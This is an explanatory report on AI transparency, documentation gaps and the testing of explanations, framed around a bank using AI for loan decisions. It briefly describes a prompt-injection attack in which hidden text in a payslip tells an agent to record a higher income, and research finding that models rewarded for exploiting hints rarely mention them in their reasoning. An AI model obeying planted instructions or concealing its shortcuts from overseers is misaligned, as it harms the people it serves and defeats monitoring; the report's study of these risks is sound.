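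In 2025, companies scored lowest on the indicators covering the training data's size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it. They satisfied 15% of these on average, compared with 25% of those on how much people use the models and for what, 26% on computing power, and 32% on risks. They did far better on safeguards for customers who build on the model (75%) and on acceptable use policies (69%). All 13 companies published their terms of use, which Wan and colleagues note can help a developer defend itself in court.

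Publishing a model's weights did not guarantee good documentation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published weights but averaged about 30 points. The AI Act's exemption for open models could therefore excuse some developers that document little.

These scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced. The AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training content took effect in August 2025, so disclosure about training data may have improved since.

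### Model cards on a public website

Thousands of smaller developers share models through the website Hugging Face, where each model can have its own card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The study found low completion rates across the cards' sections, and more popular models tended to have longer cards. Winecoff and Bogen, who reviewed this and similar research, report that fewer than 30% of model cards contained evaluation results. Many also lacked information about limitations, unsuitable uses or environmental impact. Some public documentation named the wrong licence, which could lead a company to unknowingly break a model's actual licence terms.

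A later audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found fuller model cards, at least on technical matters. It scored 100 cards from Hugging Face on how completely they covered 11 topics. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Only about 20% covered interpretability, so even developers who describe their models carefully seldom say how well anyone can understand how those models work.

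The two studies don't show that the share of cards with evaluation results has tripled, because one covered every card on the site and the other covered a sample of 100. A card can also name a metric, such as accuracy, without giving results that a deployer could use.

### Safety tests of models and agents

Companies publish more about what their models can do than about the harm they might cause. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index reported capability tests, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. The other nine may have run no tests, published the results late or kept them private, and a yes-or-no score doesn't distinguish between these. In each case, a bank that starts using a model on the day it comes out has no published risk results to consult, though results published a month later could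 still help it monitor the model.

Published results can also be hard to judge. IBM gave its model separate scores for several kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal information (higher is better). It also released the code and prompts for its risk tests, so an outsider could repeat them. None of the other 12 companies did this. The standard is strict, and there can be good reasons not to meet it. For example, publishing every prompt from a test about biological weapons might help someone build one. But without the prompts, readers have to trust the developer's description of how hard the test was.

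Only three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported how well their safeguards worked. Five named the outside organisations they had hired to assess risks. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, although overlap can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, but 40 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. It answered only 50 of the 60 new questions correctly, so its error rate on new questions is 17%, compared with 10% on the whole test.

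The gaps are larger for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or updating a customer database, with limited human involvement. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that developers generally published ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at fewer systems in more depth and tried to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence. They found no information for 17% of all fields and for 56% (135 of 240) of the fields on safety, evaluation and social impact.

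| Published information about safety | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the rest, a buyer could at best read the underlying model's card, a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Suppose the bank uses an agent to read applicants' payslips and enter the figures in its records. In an attack called prompt injection, an applicant could hide tiny white text in the file instructing the agent to enter a higher income. Tests of the model in a chat window would not show whether the agent follows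 that instruction or has permission to change the record.

Some developers disclose that a test took place but little else about it. HubSpot, a business software company, reported that its Breeze agents had undergone penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but did not report the testers' methods or findings. Perplexity had published research on preventing prompt injection but no safety evaluation of its Comet browser agent, in which security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in 2025. Comet was also among the agents that acted with the least human involvement.

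Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Some fields may therefore be empty even though the information exists, because the researchers did not find it and the developers did not supply it.

### Why documents go unused

Published information can be hard to find. In the transparency index, the AI agent found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. The researchers had a precise list and spent weeks searching. A bank employee with only an afternoon would miss much more, which may partly explain why so few end users in surveys know of these documents.

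The documents have to serve readers with different needs. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card of one or two pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares the documents for 28 models, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, which would take about two hours to read. A participant in one study that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of hard searching. In the same study, many non-technical practitioners could not identify what the model was for, even with the documentation in front of them. Developers could write a separate version for each audience, but they would have to keep every version up to date, and readers might not know which one to rely on.

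Documentation is also poor because the people who write it rarely need it. Engineers told researchers that documentation counted less toward promotion than work on the product. When they ran short of time, some copied text from the documents of older systems or left questions blank. Others wrote the document at the end of a project, when they had forgotten why they made particular choices. Some were reluctant to list possible harms because they felt unqualified to predict them or worried that a list would give readers a false sense of security.

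A document describes a system at one moment, and the system then changes. Free Systems lists nine OpenAI models released between April 2025 and September 2026, so a bank that kept up with them would have had a new document to read about every two months. Software can automatically update some of the contents, such as the size of a dataset, but it can't easily reconstruct why the developers chose that dataset or which risks they decided to accept. The parts that matter most for risk management are therefore the most likely to go out of date, as Winecoff and Bogen warn.

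Inside a company, readers can make up for a poor document by asking its author questions. Many practitioners skim the documentation and then arrange a meeting. The bank usually can't arrange a meeting with a developer that has millions of customers, so whatever the document leaves out or explains badly tends to stay unclear.

Better documentation might still change little. In one experiment, practitioners who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. But practitioners struggled to turn their concerns into a plan of action whether or not they had the documentation. Winecoff and Bogen found far more proposals for documentation than tests of whether it works, and little direct evidence that it improves governance.

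### Why developers withhold information

Developers most often give commercial reasons for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same reason for 27 of the 100 indicators in the transparency index, saying that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive position. Google argued more specifically that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of the model's design and training data, could let competitors work out its methods.

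Google also cited security, arguing that the same figures might help attackers reverse-engineer a model. It said details of its data sources could make "data poisoning" easier, in which someone plants misleading material where they expect a developer to collect it. On environmental impact, Google cited the lack of a standard way to measure it.

Companies are less likely to volunteer the two legal motives for secrecy that Wan and colleagues suggest. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A list of data sources could give future plaintiffs evidence. Publishing a model's risks could also expose the developer to claims from customers the model later harms.

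The companies that refused to take part gave other reasons. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said it had no time, and a third said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses. The third reason is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. Google might lose more by disclosing as much. IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, so its methods are probably worth less to a competitor than those behind a leading model.

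The security argument is reasonable for some items and weak for others. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues believe that this level of detail does little or no harm to security. Much of what a deployer needs, such as error rates by group, unsuitable uses and notice of new versions, would also reveal little about how to build or attack the model. Trade secrecy and security are better reasons for withholding details of how a model was built than for withholding its test results.

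A developer can also disclose sensitive information privately, to a regulator or an auditor. *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, says voluntary commitments and recent laws are moving toward this approach, but argues that private disclosure cannot replace public disclosure. Private disclosure protects secrets and may improve oversight, but a bank choosing between two models can't use information that only the regulator can see.

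### Which risk management steps the gaps obstruct

If the bank wanted to use a general-purpose model, or an agent built on one, to process loan applications, the most common omissions from developers' documentation would affect every step of its risk management.

| Step | What is often missing | How often | What the bank can't do from the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Make-up of the training data | 8 of 13 companies satisfied none of the five indicators | See which customers, languages or kinds of document the model may handle badly |
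| Analyse | Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 agents | Estimate how often the agent will cause harm |
| Evaluate | Information about third-party testing | 23 of 30 agents | Check the developer's assurances before accepting the risk |
| Treat | Evidence that safeguards work | 10 of 13 companies | Decide whether the built-in safeguards are enough |
| Monitor | Rules for numbering and retiring versions | 6 of 13 companies | Tell whether results changed because the model did |

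The bank can fill some of these gaps itself. It can run the agent on a few hundred old applications, count the errors, and repeat the test with an extra safeguard in place. That would give it much of what it needs for analysis and treatment, and perhaps better information than the developer's general tests, because the test cases would come from the bank's own kind of work. But the bank can't reconstruct the training data this way, and it can't reliably detect a new version unless it keeps repeating the test. If it has limited bargaining power with the developer, it should probably use that power to get information about the data and notice of changes.

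### What a count of disclosures leaves out

The total score is a poor guide for a particular buyer because every indicator counts equally. Disclosing how much water the training used adds as much to the score as publishing risk tests. Google and Amazon scored 41 and 39, but their results differed on 18 of the 100 indicators. A bank comparing them should ignore the totals and look up the few indicators it needs.

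Scores also depend partly on how well a company fills in the form. In 2025, the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the samples' format, which made the answers easier to compare and may well have made them more useful. But some of IBM's 31-point gain could reflect skill at answering the questions.

A point doesn't establish that a statement is true. Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had published about their agents without testing the agents. If a developer wrote that its agent asks for approval before every payment, the entry would record the safeguard whether or not it worked. The audits also didn't examine whether deployers had read the documents, understood them or changed any decision as a result.

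Even complete and accurate documentation would not explain an individual output. Suppose the bank uses IBM's model to summarise applicants' bank statements, and one summary leaves out a second income. The documentation would not explain the omission, because none of the 100 indicators covers why a model produced a particular result. Winecoff and Bogen add that documentation can warn people about possible problems, but that understanding what caused one may require explainability methods.

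The closest these audits come to explainability is an indicator of whether users can see the text a model generates before its answer. Similarly, ten of the 30 agents display a detailed record of their actions and written reasoning. The bank might learn from such a record that the model had classed the second income as a transfer between the applicant's own accounts. But the bank would need an experiment to check that this was the real cause.

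## Experiments on whether explanations are true and useful

The bank can test the model's explanation for leaving a second income out of the bank statement summary. If the model's written reasoning classed the payments as transfers between the applicant's own accounts, the bank can relabel the payments as salary and run the model again. If the new summary still omits the income, the reasoning probably did not give the real cause. If the income now appears, the result supports the explanation but does not prove it.

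Experiments on a model may show that an explanation is faithful, but it may still not help the clerk who reads it. The clerk may misunderstand it, or find it so convincing that they stop checking the statement themselves. Researchers therefore test usefulness separately, by experimenting on people.

### How to test faithfulness

An explanation usually implies something about how the model would respond to a different input. A tester can change the input and see whether the model responds that way, but the result depends on which cases the tester picks. For example, one version of the loan formula deducts an extra 30 points from anyone with both less than three years at an address and more than one missed payment. The explanation that each further year at an address adds five points is right for most applicants, so a test on typical cases would support it. But the refused applicant, with two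 years at the address and two missed payments, would gain 35 points from a third year.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes another test, called Remove and Retrain, which retrains the model without the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. If accuracy hardly falls, the explanation may have picked the wrong inputs. But retraining produces a different model, which may recover the missing information from related inputs. A bank that rents its scoring model can't run this test because it can't retrain the model.

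An analyst with access to the model's internals can change part of the model instead. Suppose the analyst believes one unit in the bank's neural network represents missed payments. The analyst can set that unit to the value it takes for someone with no missed payments. If the score doesn't rise, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, perhaps because other units carry the same information.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a language model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two characteristics, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible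 improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. They took both cases in each pair from real datasets because artificially changing a case can produce a medically implausible patient. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, by 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. They therefore seem to contain some information that an outsider could not work out from the model's answers.

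Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected it to continue again.

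Unlike this example, most of the misleading explanations did not look like concealed bias. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

Good predictions don't prove that an explanation identifies the real cause, as Rudin argued about ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. An explanation that predicts well is still valuable for monitoring, but a bank that has to tell applicants the actual reasons for a decision also needs evidence that the explanation identifies them correctly.

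### When explanation methods disagree

Testing matters more when two methods give different explanations of the same output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms in 2022. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it.

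The three-weight loan formula is simple enough to show how this happens. The table gives three attributions for the applicant who earns 45,000, has lived at their address for two years and has missed two payments.

| Input | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | +90 | −10 |
| Years at address | +5 | +10 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −80 | −60 |
| Most important input | Missed payments | Income | Missed payments |

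The gradient is the effect of raising each input by one unit, so it depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands, income's gradient would be +20, and income would rank above the address. Gradient × input multiplies that effect by the applicant's own figure, which is equivalent to comparing the applicant with someone who has zeros in every field. SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant. Income is therefore the largest positive contribution under gradient × input and a small negative one under SHAP, though all the numbers are correct.

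Krishna and colleagues defined measures of such differences. One is feature agreement, the fraction of the top inputs that two methods share. Gradient × input ranks income first and missed payments second, while SHAP ranks missed payments first and address second, so their feature agreement on the top two inputs is 1/2. Rank agreement also requires each shared input to hold the same position, so it is zero here.

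The researchers applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on COMPAS data, which has seven. On news articles, where every word is an input, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being ranked. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked larger regions very similarly (correlation of 0.90), but two gradient-based methods produced almost uncorrelated rankings of single pixels (0.001).

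In a separate online study, the researchers showed data scientists and academics pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. It is better to decide what one wants to know before choosing a method. A bank that wants to know why an applicant did worse than average can use SHAP on the loan formula, while one that wants to know the effect of a small change in an input can use the gradient.

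That resolves the disagreement for the formula, where every method is exact. On a neural network, some methods only approximate the model, so a disagreement may mean that at least one explanation is wrong, but the bank can't work out which one from the disagreement alone.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. A risk manager would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training also changes the model, so the bank would have to check its accuracy again. Tracking agreement is mainly useful for spotting possible problems, since a sudden fall for one group of applicants would be a reason to examine how the model treats them.

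### Whether language models mention what changed their answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Something missing from this text may have determined the answer, even though the text is easy to read as an explanation.

The hint test looks for such omissions. A tester asks a question and records the model's answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. The hint might be a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the tester checks whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

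acknowledgement rate = switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Suppose the model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of them. The rate is 50 / 200, or 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, because the hint did not change those answers.

Anthropic researchers used this test in a 2025 paper, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports its results as Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioning the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The Anthropic researchers also found that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time, so a developer who reads the reasoning to look for cheating would miss nearly all of it.

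Young then tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hint was a planted earlier answer (35.5%) or the user's own opinion (53.9%). A loan officer who writes "this one looks fine to me" before asking for an assessment unintentionally gives the model a hint by stating an opinion.

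The higher rates among these models don't establish that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025, because the rate depends on the scoring method. A keyword search, for example, counts any mention of the hint, whereas a stricter judge may require a statement that the hint affected the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 switched answers. The overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and by 43.4 points for one kind of hint. The ranking of some models also changed with the method.

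If a hint points to the right answer, the model might have reached that answer on a second attempt even without the hint. *CRoS* (2026) describes a more careful version of the test that uses only questions the model answers correctly without help, adds hints that point to wrong answers, and replaces multiple choice with open-ended questions so that the model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

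People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who can read the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 switched answers from 12 models. The reasoning alone mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, the final answer alone in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. By subtraction, both mentioned it in about a third. Several leading developers now show customers only a summary of the reasoning. This lack of transparency may prevent a bank from running the same check on the full text to find out how good the explanations are.

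*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes that failing to mention a hint proves a chain of thought unfaithful. The 2025 version argues that a network performs many calculations in parallel, so any step-by-step account has to leave some out. Such an account may be incomplete without being false. In the 2026 version, the researchers report that giving models a larger reasoning budget raised the share that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions it.

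An incomplete explanation is different from a false one, but it can do just as much damage. If a bank's model refuses an applicant partly because of a clerk's offhand remark, and its reasoning lists only income and missed payments, the applicant will dispute the wrong things. The bank's reviewers would also have no reason to stop clerks from adding remarks.

The test also works only on models that follow hints. Mayne and colleagues argue that models do this less as they improve, and quote Anthropic's admission in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Newer models still follow some hints, so the test still works, but it yields fewer cases. Predicting a model's behaviour on related inputs doesn't depend on tricking the model, so it is the more promising test for future systems.

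### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's outputs by examining its internal calculations rather than the explanations it generates. For instance, researchers might train a simple detector on the network's internal values to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. Young cites earlier work that looked for signs of whether an answer was correct, and suggests that such methods could reveal gaps that reading the chain of thought could not.

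A detector can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model used it. The loan network might hold a clear trace of an applicant's age because age correlates with income and time at an address. To find out whether age affected the score, an analyst would have to alter the trace and see whether the score changed. If it did, the bank would have found a fairness risk that a list of the model's official inputs would not reveal.

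Even a successful experiment of this kind explains only one influence on the output, while a refused applicant may want a full account of the decision. The experiment also requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model usually lacks. For such a bank, the practical option is to change the inputs and observe how the output changes.

### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

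People, like predictor models, can use a language model's explanations to anticipate what it will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants who had read a model's explanations predicted its answers to altered questions more accurately and were more confident in their predictions. The explanations made them less likely to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

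Predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, including the weight on each input, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

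In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did. Most people would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, far more than they could plausibly be worth in such a small home. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with lower prices, produced the same result.

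Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The formula may have shown people so many numbers that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. People who understood the formula had also just used it to guess the model's price, and this high figure may have pulled their own estimates up (an effect called anchoring). In the third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who didn't see it.

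The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's price. Those who saw the formula still did worse, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. This is consistent with information overload but isn't conclusive, because the message showed people where to look as well as compensating for any distraction.

The visible formula can still be useful. The researchers used the weights to work out which apartments the model would get badly wrong. A bank's risk staff could do the same with the loan formula before anyone uses it, by looking for applicants whose unusual details would produce an absurd score. Visible workings may thus help identify risks in advance while doing little for a clerk with a queue of cases to process.

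Explanations may also fail to reduce over-reliance, the habit of accepting advice even when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without plain-language explanations. The explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. But the gain came from people accepting correct advice more often. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

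Suppose the bank's system makes 100 wrong recommendations and its clerks behave like these participants. The clerks would let through 60 without explanations and about 62 with them. If the bank relies on clerks to catch errors, explanations would not strengthen that safeguard, though they might still speed up the handling of correct recommendations.

### What the pooled results show

Two recent analyses combine many such experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on experiments in which people sorted cases into categories (XAI stands for explainable AI). *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review. Both express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. The ranges in the table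 are 95% intervals.

| Analysis | Compared groups | Difference in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Haag | People with AI and explanations, against people with no AI | +0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Haag | People with AI and explanations, against people with AI only | +0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Haag | The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Berger and colleagues | People with AI and explanations but no feedback, against the better of person or AI alone | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
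| Berger and colleagues | People with AI, explanations and feedback, against the better of person or AI alone | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

If performance follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with the AI and its explanations does better than a randomly chosen person without them about 64% of the time. For a difference of 0.09, the figure is about 53%, close to the 50% that would mean no difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice, and explanations add little.

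Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Studies with a high risk of bias reported an average benefit of 0.28, more than five times the benefit in the most rigorous studies. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that use feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples, so switching types alone is unlikely to produce a large improvement. The averages also combine very different tasks, and an explanation that helps people with one task may distract them in another.

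People may have done better with explanations despite the −0.31 from Berger and colleagues. Suppose the AI alone is right in 90 cases out of 100, a clerk alone in 70, and the clerk with the AI and its explanations in 85. The clerk gets 15 more cases right with this help, but the combination is still less accurate than the AI alone. If the bank adds a human reviewer to a system that already performs well, the reviewer may therefore lower overall accuracy while the bank counts the review as a safeguard.

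The estimate appears to depend on feedback. It was 0.60 higher in studies that gave explanations and also told people the right answer after each case, although the interval for that difference reaches down to zero. This is probably because people can learn from the right answers when the AI's reasons are trustworthy. But only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none randomly assigned participants to receive it or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

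A bank can't give its clerks this kind of feedback on live cases, because the outcomes arrive years later or not at all. It could have them practise on old loans with known outcomes, showing the score and its explanation first and the outcome afterwards. But these would include only applicants the bank had approved, so clerks would learn little about wrongful refusals.

Explanations can also help people decide when to hand over a task. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions for money and could delegate any of them to an AI system. Experts who received an explanation of the system's overall logic at the start judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This benefit is different from helping people spot errors in the AI's advice.

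### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

These experiments cover only a small share of the proposed explanation methods. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests or interviews with people. The researchers read these, set aside 16 that were off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method on people.

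The true share is probably higher. A paper that tested its method on 20 nurses but called them only "nurses" in the abstract would not be among the 253. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated their methods with users. They point out that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested a method on people.

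Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Others relied on students, or on two or three experts, and some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. A "yes" doesn't show that someone understood the explanation or would notice a wrong one. The specialists who said in interviews that these tools were insufficient for their goals therefore have little published evidence to help them choose a better one.

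There is also little direct evidence on documentation, as Winecoff and Bogen found in their review. *Knowing (Not) to Know* comes close to testing a document, because participants received a general account of the system before they started instead of a reason for each output. But that account described how the system reaches its predictions, not the tests, data and limits that make up most of a model card.

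An experiment that compared the two kinds of information would be more useful to a bank. It could show all credit officers the same scores and randomly assign each officer to receive a model card, reasons for each score, both or neither. Some scores would be wrong because the model had not been trained on similar applicants, and others because the applicant's file contained false entries. The model card should help officers catch the first kind of error, and the reasons should help them catch the second. If each helped only with its own kind of error, that would be direct evidence that a bank can't substitute one for the other.

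### What short laboratory tasks can show

The typical study that Berger and colleagues re-analysed had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Such studies are good for isolating a cause. If two randomly assigned groups see the same advice and only one sees an explanation, the explanation is the most likely reason for any difference between them. Such studies can also disprove an assumption, as the apartment experiments did by showing that seeing how a model works does not always make its mistakes easier to notice.

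The results are harder to apply to professionals. Participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public, recruited online and paid between $1 and $2.50 regardless of their answers. A credit officer knows more about the subject, has more to lose from a mistake, and works with the same system for months. This experience might make errors easier to recognise, or it might make the officer complacent, since someone who has seen 500 correct scores in a row may barely glance at the next one. A session of 30 cases can't show which effect is stronger.

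Most of these tasks also have a right answer that the participant can choose from a short list. They resemble a clerk's review of a single application more than a risk assessment of a whole system. Risk staff have to think of failures that nobody has listed, ask a vendor for missing records, estimate how many people an error would affect and decide whether the bank should accept the risk. They can take several weeks, consult colleagues and run their own tests. An explanation that adds almost nothing to a clerk's accuracy might still help risk staff discover that the model relies on postcodes.

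The bank could get better evidence from a trial in its own offices. It could add old applications with known errors to the clerks' normal work, show explanations to a random half of the clerks, and count how many errors each half reports over several months. It could also give separate teams of risk staff the same system with different information and compare the lists of risks they produce. Such trials would be slower and more expensive than an online experiment, and a bank may have too few risk staff to detect anything but a large difference.

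## What financial supervisors have found

Banks and insurers have worked under official guidance on model risk for longer than most other users of AI. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997 and, with the Federal Reserve, on models in general in 2011. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned in 2001 that credit ratings gave no confidence if they came from a "black box" that a bank's own staff did not understand well.

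Pérez-Cruz and colleagues examined how well neural networks and large language models fit this kind of guidance. They wrote for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, and reviewed six documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, as well as international standards. Their paper, an expert reading of rules and practice, gives no figures for losses caused by opaque models and no count of models that failed validation. It can therefore show where a rule and a complex model conflict, but not how often the conflict costs money. Supervisors may know more than they publish, because they usually keep the results of their examinations confidential.

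### Access comes before explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat transparency as a precondition for supervision. How much of a model a supervisor can see depends on whether the bank built it, whether it is open or closed, and whether a vendor owns it. A supervisor who cannot see the whole system and its suppliers may be unable to judge whether anyone can explain the system's outputs.

Suppose the bank tells its supervisor that SHAP attributions explain every refused loan. To check this, the supervisor needs to know which model produced the scores, which applicants formed the baseline, and whether the vendor adjusts any scores afterwards. If it does, the attributions could accurately explain the model's score but still give the wrong reasons for the refusal. Access to this information lets the supervisor discover the problem, though it doesn't guarantee that a good explanation exists.

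The paper does not always keep to this distinction. In its conclusion, the paper notes that firms don't know how developers trained the large language models they use, and calls this a "lack of explainability". But the paper defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output, so missing training records are a lack of transparency. A supervisor who followed the conclusion literally might tell a bank to buy better explanation software when the bank needed documents from the developer.

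### Where the guidelines assume an explanation

Most of the guidelines never mention explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that they still contain requirements that are hard to meet without it, from board level to the final audit.

Under many guidelines, a bank's directors and senior managers should understand its models well enough to challenge them. With the three-weight loan formula, a director could ask why one more year at an address counts as much as 2,500 of extra income. A neural network has no fixed trade-off like this to question, because the effect of each input varies with all the others. Longer documents wouldn't help much, since research cited in the paper suggests that people can follow only about seven rules at once. The directors could still question the network's test results and known limits. International standards for capital models make them responsible for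 understanding the consequences and limitations of a model's output, which is mostly a matter of transparency.

The guidelines also require documentation that sets out a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. A network's developer can record the data, the design and the training method. But nobody decided how the network should weigh a missed payment against a recent move, because it acquired those weights in training. The developer can therefore fully document how the network was made without describing how it reaches a score.

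Validation is even harder. It requires people who did not build the model to judge whether it is suitable and conceptually sound. They can check that each input to the loan formula moves the score in a sensible direction and by an amount that fits the repayment records. But for the network, they have to rely on post hoc explanations, which can be unfaithful or contradict one another. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that these explanations can be unstable. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, so two almost identical applicants might receive different reasons.

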